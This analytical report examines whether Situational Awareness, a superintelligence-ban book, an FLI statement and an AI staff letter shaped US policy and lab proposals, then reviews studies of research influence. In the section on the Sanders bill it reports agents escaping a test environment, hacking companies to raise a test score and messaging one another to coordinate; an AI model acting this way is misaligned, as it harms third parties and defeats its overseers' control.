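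The commission's research does little to explain why it chose this goal. The chapter drew on consultations with experts and a hearing in February 2024, four months before the essays. Helberg and Michael Wessel chaired a panel at that hearing, according to testimony from CSET. The chapter's key findings describe Chinese investment in models, chips and military uses of AI, but they do not include the claim that China was racing to build AGI. Helberg made that claim himself in a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint. Because the recommendation goes well beyond the findings, it probably came from the commissioners' own views, which could have come from *Situational Awareness*, Palantir, or the same Silicon Valley conversations that Aschenbrenner was writing up.

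The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) reported in mid-July that Donald Trump's allies were drafting an executive order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. They could have borrowed the phrase from Aschenbrenner's essays, published six weeks earlier, but their plan was for weapons, and they also wanted to cut regulation, which he had not asked for.

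The evidence that *Situational Awareness* changed the commission's recommendation is weak. Kuiken could improve it considerably by stating when he first proposed the idea and whether he had read the essays by then. If he proposed it before June 2024, the essays could not have been his source.

The recommendation was only advice, and Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025, Kuiken's fellow commissioner Randall Schriver was still taking the report around Washington, and Congress was occupied with its budget.

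The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, was the closest Washington came to the project Aschenbrenner had predicted. It put the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on using AI to speed up science, and Trump's order invoked the Manhattan Project by name. It otherwise bore little resemblance to Aschenbrenner's prediction, because it did not take over the companies that build the most advanced models, which was the core of that prediction. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), written from a Chinese research institute, argued that the wartime model of concentrating resources on a single breakthrough does not suit AI.

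### Biden's memorandum, chips and data centres

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. Among other things, it told agencies to help protect American AI developers from foreign spies, one of Aschenbrenner's main concerns. But an executive order of October 2023 had already given Biden's staff 270 days to write the memorandum, so the essays fail the hoop test as its origin. They appeared while the staff were still drafting and could have influenced the passages on security. Because earlier advice, such as Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony, could also have done so, the grade is "none shown".

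Chip exports are a better test, because Aschenbrenner gave clear advice that a government could reject. He wanted to keep advanced computing power from authoritarian governments and objected in particular to building the largest clusters in the Middle East. "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" he asked in an interview that accompanied the essays.

Washington went on to allow some sales of advanced chips to the Gulf and China. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essays' forecasts with events up to May 2026. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A month later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% cut for the government. In January 2026 officials stopped refusing licences for such sales by default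 and began judging each case separately.

These decisions count against the claim that *Situational Awareness* guided the administration on chips, though some officials may still have found it persuasive. An official could agree that America was in a race and still think the best way to win was to sell American chips everywhere, so that other countries would depend on them. Biden's worldwide chip framework of January 2025 fits the essays better, but it continued a policy that predated them. The grade for export policy is again "none shown".

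Federal support for data centres moved in the direction Aschenbrenner wanted. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, and that July Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large projects. According to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*, projects could qualify for the faster permits with at least $500 million in committed spending or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand.

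There are simpler explanations for both orders. Fortune (2025) traced Trump's AI agenda to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires and to the technology investors who had backed his campaign. Companies that wanted to build data centres had strong reasons to ask for faster permits. Researchers were writing more practical advice, such as *Compute in America*, which proposed policies for building secure five-gigawatt clusters within three to five years. Aschenbrenner reported in June 2024 that companies were already scrambling for every available power contract and transformer. Those plans existed before he wrote, so the building boom is weak evidence that he caused it. The grade for data centres is also "none shown".

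### How the forecasts turned out

The accuracy of *Situational Awareness* does not prove that it changed policy, though readers sometimes treat it as a sign of influence. A forecast can come true because the forecaster understood a trend, and Aschenbrenner was much better at predicting technology than politics.

*Situational Awareness* has a strong record on technical predictions. The best model it cited scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and it predicted that models would master the test within a generation or two. By May 2026 the top score was above 94%. It also predicted that models would improve greatly if developers let them think for longer before answering, and OpenAI released a model that did this about three months later. It correctly predicted a shortage of electricity as well.

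His political forecasts have done worse so far.

| What Aschenbrenner expected or advised | What had happened by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading laboratories merge into a national project by 2027 or 2028 | They remain rivals, though some have defence contracts |
| Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power | Congress has passed nothing on that scale, and private companies are paying for most of the building |
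| Democracies form a coalition to develop AGI together | The United States makes separate commercial deals with individual countries |
| Washington keeps advanced chips from authoritarian rivals | Washington allows some sales to China and large sales to Gulf states |
| The United States builds its clusters at home, using natural gas | Companies are doing so, with faster federal permits |

It is too early to call the political forecasts in Situational Awareness wrong, since Aschenbrenner's deadline for the government project runs to 2028. The government has also become more involved since Dubach's comparison ended, for example by restricting frontier models in the summer of 2026. That fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that national security officials would take an interest once AI frightened them. But he expected the systems themselves to frighten them, so the government's greater involvement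 is not evidence that his essays had an effect.

### The investment fund

The best-documented consequence of *Situational Awareness* is a hedge fund of the same name, which Aschenbrenner launched alongside the essays. It buys shares in companies that should profit from the growth of AI, such as chipmakers and electricity producers, and bets against industries that might fall behind. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on the future of AI whom Aschenbrenner had thanked in the essays, became the fund's director of research.

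The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) reported that filings released in February 2026 showed about $5.5 billion of exposure to American shares across nearly 30 holdings. The largest was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and several bitcoin miners, whose sites already have the large electricity connections that AI data centres need.

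The first total is money under management, while the second comes from a form that lists holdings of American shares and can include options, counted at the full value of the shares they refer to. A fund can therefore report far more exposure than its investors have put in, so the filings do not prove that the fund more than tripled in a few months.

Aschenbrenner launched the essays and the fund at the same time, and he based both on the same beliefs about AI, so it is hard to credit the essays with creating the fund. His main backers already knew him. Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021. They may have seen drafts, but the essays were published too late to have persuaded them to supply the first money. Some former colleagues suspected he was planning the fund while still at OpenAI.

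The essays probably did more to attract later investors. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put his own money into the fund, told Fortune that he had found the paper "provocative" and was struck by Aschenbrenner and Shulman's inside knowledge of the AI industry. Fortune reports that investors saw unusual foresight in both the essays and Aschenbrenner's early trades. AI shares fell after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and the fund bought while others sold. A major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine."

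There is moderate evidence that *Situational Awareness* led people to invest in the fund. Duncan's testimony is specific, but he now advises the fund and gains if it does well. After the fund made large profits, investors also had a reason to join whether or not they had read the essays. The evidence that the fund would not have existed without the essays is weak, since Aschenbrenner had rich acquaintances who already thought highly of him.

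Aschenbrenner's fund makes his influence on policy harder to judge. Faster permits for power plants would help many of its holdings, so readers have reason to ask whose interests his advice serves. Sholto Douglas, a friend and former housemate who works at Anthropic, thinks Aschenbrenner set up the fund partly to gain a credible voice in finance. If Douglas is right, Aschenbrenner's influence on policymakers may now depend more on the money he manages than on what he wrote in 2024.

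### Did he speed up the race he described?

Some people who worry about AI risk think Aschenbrenner made the danger worse. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", because each side speeds up when it hears that the other is racing. Aaronson feared that officials who wanted to accelerate AI whatever the risks would use the essays whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* praised many of the technical forecasts but objected that it scarcely matters which country wins if the race leaves too little time to learn how to control superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner admits is very hard.

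The commission's recommendation drew similar criticism. In March 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, published a paper opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI. They warned that an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) supported a large national effort but preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it had involved much more of society than the secret work on the bomb.

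Aschenbrenner's defence is that the race was coming anyway and that a comfortable lead would make caution possible. A country several months ahead could delay a training run to check that its systems were safe, while one level with its rival could not. He also proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including undemocratic ones, if they agreed not to build their own. This position is more careful than his critics sometimes allow, but its weakness is that a government can race and ignore the conditions. American policy since 2025 looks rather like that, with faster building at home but no offer to share the benefits and no coalition of democracies.

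That pattern doesn't show that he caused the acceleration. American export controls and the commission's hearing on the rivalry came before the essays, and DeepSeek's release frightened investors and politicians far more suddenly than any essay could. One governance researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had mostly packaged what was already "common wisdom" inside the laboratories, and Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essays a synthesis of conversations in Silicon Valley. He may still have brought these views to officials sooner than they would otherwise have heard them.

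The fund's contribution to the race is probably small. The former strategist argued that a fund of this size provides meaningful capital for AI. But when a fund buys listed shares, the money usually goes to another investor. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) put worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. Even if the fund's entire $5.5 billion exposure had gone directly into construction, it would have paid for about half a percent of that.

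The evidence that *Situational Awareness* sped up the race is therefore weak. Its most plausible effect was on how officials talked, since it gave them a vivid account of AGI as a weapon that China might get first. That would be conceptual use, and Kuiken's argument to his fellow commissioners may be an example.

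## Have later calls to slow or ban superintelligence led to bills or company commitments?

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China did. Since then, a best-selling book and a public statement have called for a ban on building it, and staff at rival AI companies have asked for ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary.

Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to discuss limits on their models and had published proposals by then, but no binding commitments.

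### What each text asks for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would end up with goals nobody chose and would kill everyone. They want a treaty to halt work on more capable AI everywhere. For example, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. This limit is so unusual that finding it in a bill would be good evidence that the bill drew on the book.

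In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which had published the 2023 pause letter, wrote and circulated a much shorter statement (Fortune, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Unlike the book's treaty, the prohibition would let companies keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence.

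The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026 with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of rival companies. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

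Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Soares complained that the letter played down the danger. He compared AI to a bridge that officials would close at once because some experts thought it would very probably collapse. Mowshowitz defended the letter's vague wording because it let people with different views sign. The vague wording also makes the letter's influence harder to trace, since many later positions would be compatible with it.

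### Sanders and the October statement

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Sanders tells an interviewer that well-informed people fear losing control of AI |
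| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book |
| October 2025 | FLI publishes its statement |
| 25 March 2026 | Sanders quotes the statement in a bill on data centres |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| 28 July 2026 | AI company staff publish their letter |
| 3 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar announce the ban |
| 23 September 2026 | Sanders and Casar unveil the bill |

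Sanders was already worried about losing control of AI in July 2025, so none of the three texts could have started his concern. In February 2026, after meeting technology leaders in California, he called for action to "slow this thing down", as Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'*.

Sanders's office had certainly seen the October statement by March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The act would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy bills. In its findings he quoted the statement's call for a prohibition and a long passage from the pause letter. These are two of sixteen items, mostly remarks by billionaires and company heads, so he may have been collecting support for a policy he already wanted.

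Sanders also knew Max Tegmark, FLI's president, who spoke on a panel that Sanders held that spring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Sanders then invited him to brief senators privately on 16 September alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the statement (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The briefing came after Sanders had announced the ban but a week before he unveiled the bill, so it could have affected only the bill's details.

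But Sanders had read the statement by March and did not propose a ban on superintelligence then, so something else probably explains why he proposed one in September.

### The escape from OpenAI

The most likely explanation is the incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

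Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) opened his case for the ban in *Pause AI Development NOW* with messages the agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective." His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the bill as a response to "these recent events" and a way to hold companies to their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each pledged to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous. The release doesn't mention the book, the October statement or the staff letter.

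In his own essay, Sanders quoted the staff letter's warning that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", placing it between similar remarks by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk. He described the signatories as scientists, although the letter calls them employees. The evidence that the letter led to the bill is weak, because he could have made the same argument from those remarks and the incident, and because he wanted an immediate pause, which the letter did not request.

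Public opinion gave politicians another reason to act. In polling released with the October statement, 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that by September 2026 possible presidential candidates were hurrying to publish AI plans. Public opinion may explain their hurry better than it explains Sanders's bill, because he had been raising the subject for more than a year.

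### How closely the bill matches the texts

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors did not copy the definition in FLI's statement, which describes more powerful AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

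FLI would allow superintelligence once scientists and the public accepted it, while Sanders and Casar would ban it permanently. They would also pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first of six traits, the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The magazine, which generally opposes regulation, points out that the bill's sponsors described current models as able to automate research. If they were right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. In practice, that would be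 closer to the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want than to FLI's prohibition.

Even so, there is little evidence that the book influenced the Sanders–Casar bill. Sanders did not mention the book in his September essay, and the bill's summary contains no limit on chips. The grade for the book's effect on the bill is "none shown". Gambino did not name the people Sanders met in California. If they included Yudkowsky or Soares, that would be a reason to reconsider the grade.

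There is moderate evidence that the October statement influenced the bill. Sanders quoted the statement's call to prohibit superintelligence less than six months before he proposed a ban, and he had met the head of the organisation that wrote it. But a ban is also an obvious response for anyone who thinks the technology might kill everyone, and the July incident explains the timing better. An email showing that his staff used the statement to start drafting the bill would strengthen the evidence. A draft ban from before October 2025 would show that the statement was not the bill's source.

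The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, did not endorse it and asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it as individuals.

In November Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thought might attract some Republicans. He had earlier posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), a day after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, mostly because of AI's use in research. METR's report may therefore have done more than any of the three texts to prompt the narrower proposal, though the timing is only circumstantial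 evidence.

### A bill that credits Soares

The best evidence that the book influenced legislation comes from a different bill, Representative Brad Sherman's AI Research and Threat Assessment Act. In a press release, Sherman's office used the book's title to summarise the risk and said he developed the bill "in consultation with one of the book's two authors, Nate Soares".

This testimony is unusually direct about who helped, but it credits Soares's advice, not a reading of the book. His institute had been making the same case for years, and he could have advised Sherman without publishing anything. The book may have made Sherman more willing to call him. The evidence that the book influenced the bill is moderate, and a record of how the two men first came into contact could strengthen or weaken it.

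Sherman did not give Soares and Yudkowsky what they wanted. In the release, he complains that companies do almost no research on catastrophic risks, but he also calls any future pause unlikely.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did after the staff letter

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. OpenAI wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The evidence that the letter prompted these endorsements is strong, because without it there would have been nothing to endorse. However, the endorsements required little of the companies, since the letter called for government action.

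Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training that summer, which is direct testimony that the breach, rather than the letter, caused the pause. He also told a podcast that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring models by perplexity, which is

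perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i]

where p_i is the probability the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next in a text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so a lower number means better prediction.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This last objection is serious because a company could make its model much better at long tasks through trial and error while its ability to predict text stayed under the limit.

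Several details connect these proposals to the staff letter. Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed it, the title of Kaplan's reply repeats the letter's name, and a measure of capability is the kind of technical tool the signatories wanted. But the shared signatories also suggest that the letter and the proposals had a common cause. Anthropic had argued in June, before the letter and before OpenAI disclosed the breach, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI research. Kaplan could have written much the same reply without the letter.

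Another letter more closely resembles OpenAI's proposal. On 4 September, state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on the laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Like Altman and Brockman, the legislators wanted companies to make an agreement among themselves, whereas the staff had asked Washington to support an international effort. There is no record that OpenAI was responding to the legislators either.

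The companies also faced pressure from their own employees. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Executives also had commercial reasons to propose their own limits, because a bill in Congress would ban some of their products.

The evidence that the staff letter led to the companies' late-2026 proposals is weak. A message from Altman or Brockman citing the letter would strengthen it, while a draft of the OpenAI plan from before 28 July would rule out the letter as the plan's origin. Neither company's proposal is a commitment, because the laboratories would still have to agree on a measure, a number and someone to check it.

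The letter's request to the US government has had no documented effect, so its grade is "none shown". Eight weeks after the letter was published, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. He was due to discuss AI safety with Xi Jinping that week, but Xi had his own reasons to raise the subject, and no record connects their talks to the letter.

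## How often does writing change decisions when the effect can be measured?

The calls to slow AI became well known partly because politicians and companies responded to them. Most reports on AI policy get no response, and researchers rarely search archives for signs of their influence. A list of famous cases therefore can't show how often writing changes decisions, however carefully an investigator judges each one.

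The people who tell these stories may also exaggerate a text's influence, even when it had very little. Authors need to show that their work matters, and their funders want to have backed a success. Opponents of a policy may exaggerate too, because a rule looks less legitimate if outsiders wrote it. Senator Cruz had this reason to exaggerate RAND's part in Biden's executive order.

Counting only famous texts can greatly overstate how often writing changes decisions. Suppose 200 reports in one year urge governments to do something about AI. Ten become famous, and good records show that four of those ten changed a decision, a rate of 40%. If none of the other 190 changed anything, the rate for all 200 is 2%. If six of them had an effect that nobody noticed, it is 5%. For a famous report, 40% is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that it changed a decision, but a donor deciding whether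 to pay for a new report should start much lower, because nobody knows in advance which reports will become famous.

### Brazilian mayors

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a group of officials first and then giving the information to some of them at random. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a national convention. They invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on research about reminder letters, which get more people to pay their taxes, and did not invite the other 937. Surveyors phoned the mayors' towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

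About 32% of the towns in the uninvited group adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be from roughly zero to 20 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised adoption by about 4 points on average. Publishing a report is more like sending an invitation than holding a session, since many of the officials an author hopes to reach will never read it.

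In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked officials to guess how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed them the result of a trial. On average the officials moved their guesses towards the result, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

The mayors' experiment is good evidence that research can change what a government does, but this change was especially easy to make. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, Brazilian mayors have wide powers, and an association the mayors trusted hosted the session. The researchers also could not rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well.

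A national AI law costs companies money and needs the agreement of many people, and its supporters can't point to trials showing that it works. A typical paper on AI policy therefore probably has a smaller effect on any one decision than the session in Brazil had. The experiment did not measure whether research gradually changes how officials think about a problem, which might matter more for AI.

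### American cities and their own trials

Some American cities had an even better reason to act on evidence, because they had helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve government letters and emails. In one trial, the city sent some people its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines and others a simpler version, then counted how many in each group paid.

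The cities adopted a new version after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The results made surprisingly little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had appeared to backfire.

Whether the city was already sending the message mattered far more. Cities kept 14 of 21 changes to existing messages, but only 6 of 52 messages they had created for a trial. Existing letters had assigned staff and a routine for sending them, while someone had to find time to keep a new one going. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful changes, the employees ranked priority from their leaders first and stronger evidence among the least helpful.

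Every city learned its own results, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their letters anyway. The 27% therefore does not measure how often evidence changes a decision. It is still low, considering that the cities had helped to design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began.

If AI policy works similarly, a text is more likely to change something a government is already preparing than to start something new. California's expert report changed an existing bill, while the Gladstone report asked for a new federal agency that Congress did not create. Two cases chosen with hindsight can't confirm the pattern, and a letter about traffic fines is very different from a federal law.

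### State legislators

In an experiment described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff partnered with an AI think tank to email messages about AI to more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information, some told a story, and those sent to a comparison group gave only background on the think tank. According to the researchers' summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), one story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

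Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. The increases are relative, so if 3% of offices would have engaged anyway, a 34% increase brings the figure to only about 4%. The experiment shows what gets legislators' attention, an early step towards a decision, but it did not test whether anyone voted differently.

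Experiments that measure legislators' positions have had mixed results. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. It found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions.

The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* gives a more optimistic account of lawmakers, which includes Zelizer's work in a Southern state legislature. He briefed about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, a group of members with a shared interest. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the bills he had explained with those he had not.

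The messenger may explain some of the difference, since legislators have more reason to trust a caucus of their colleagues than a lobbyist. If so, the same argument about AI could persuade an official or not depending on who presents it, and anyone who studies only the text would miss this.

### Warnings about AI and their readers

Experiments on warnings about AI have mostly tested members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest set, three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

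The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the 2023 extinction statement had argued. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants also thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. This is fairly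 good evidence against the critics' claim as it applies to readers, but not as it applies to governments.

Longer texts may have larger effects. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, a central worry in many such warnings.

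The change in views about safety testing is less certain than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, and all in the same order. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times. Hou and colleagues also gave 718 other people neutral articles that described AI in either more or less human terms, and the wording made little difference. The content of a text seems to matter more than this aspect of its style, at least for a single reading.

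*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges, and it moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

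People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This matters for decision-makers because someone who has followed the debate for years, as Holden Karnofsky had before *Superintelligence* came out, has probably heard most of the arguments already.

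The Harvard survey is weak evidence about the book itself. The audience had heard a short talk, a longer conversation that included counterarguments, and a Q&A. They had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the survey.

Campaigners have tested which warnings appeal most. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Of six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Because people had to choose, a theme could rank last even if every message persuaded them. Picking a message is also much easier than writing to a politician, so the ranking may not predict which messages would lead people to act.

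### From opinions to decisions

Readers who become more worried about AI may not act on that worry, and may have forgotten it a month later. None of these studies of AI warnings followed readers beyond a single session or survey. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in some experiments about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their main findings concern beliefs. Even a lasting change in public opinion affects policy only if voters care enough about the subject for politicians to notice.

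Trippenbach and colleagues report that in 2025 people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared. These findings are evidence against the idea that the two texts worked by raising public concern.

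The texts could still have influenced decisions by persuading a few officials. When the public pays little attention to a subject, insiders have more freedom to set policy on it, and a text that persuades one well-placed adviser could have more effect than one that slightly worries a million readers. Public surveys would not detect this influence.

### What citation databases count

Many organisations measure their influence by counting citations in policy documents. Overton, a commercial database, collects documents from governments, international bodies and think tanks and links them to the research they cite. An organisation can look up everything it has published, including the papers that no policy document cites, and so calculate what share of its work is cited.

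The database misses influence that leaves no reference. Laws and executive orders seldom cite research, so a search would not connect the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order to the paper that suggested it. The database also can't include conversations or private drafts like RAND's. Open letters and essays are harder to track than journal articles because officials often mention them without a formal reference.

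Citation counts also include references that had no effect on a decision. A think tank's report can count as a policy document even if no official reads it, so the counts are a better measure of a text's visibility in policy circles than of its effect on decisions.

### A better test

A fairer test would start before anyone knew which texts would become famous. Investigators could list, for example, every report from a fixed set of organisations over two years that asks a named public body to take a specific action on AI. They would then follow every report, including those that led to no action, as DellaVigna and colleagues did with all 73 trials.

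On the day each report appeared, forecasters would register a prediction naming the decision it might change, a deadline, and any unusual details that would count as a textual match if they reappeared in the decision. If authors shared their reports under embargo, forecasters could also estimate how likely each decision was before officials had read anything. Suppose forecasters expected governments to take 12 of 200 recommended actions without the reports, and governments took 20. The reports might then explain about eight of those 20 actions.

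That figure would be only as accurate as the forecasts. *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities* (2022), an online survey run by the cities study's researchers, collected predictions before they released their results. Forecasters predicted an overall adoption rate of 32%, close to the actual 27%. But they expected the rate to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages than for new ones, and the actual gap was 55.

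Interviews should take place within weeks of a decision, before any success can influence how people describe it. Before naming any report, the interviewer would ask officials what had shaped their thinking. Investigators could promise to seal the answers for some years, which would make officials more willing to talk and less able to use the interview to claim credit or avoid blame.

Investigators would also save each draft of a bill or rule and compare the versions from before and after a report came out. California publishes its drafts, which makes this easy. Drafts of executive orders usually stay private, so investigators might have to wait for the archives to open.

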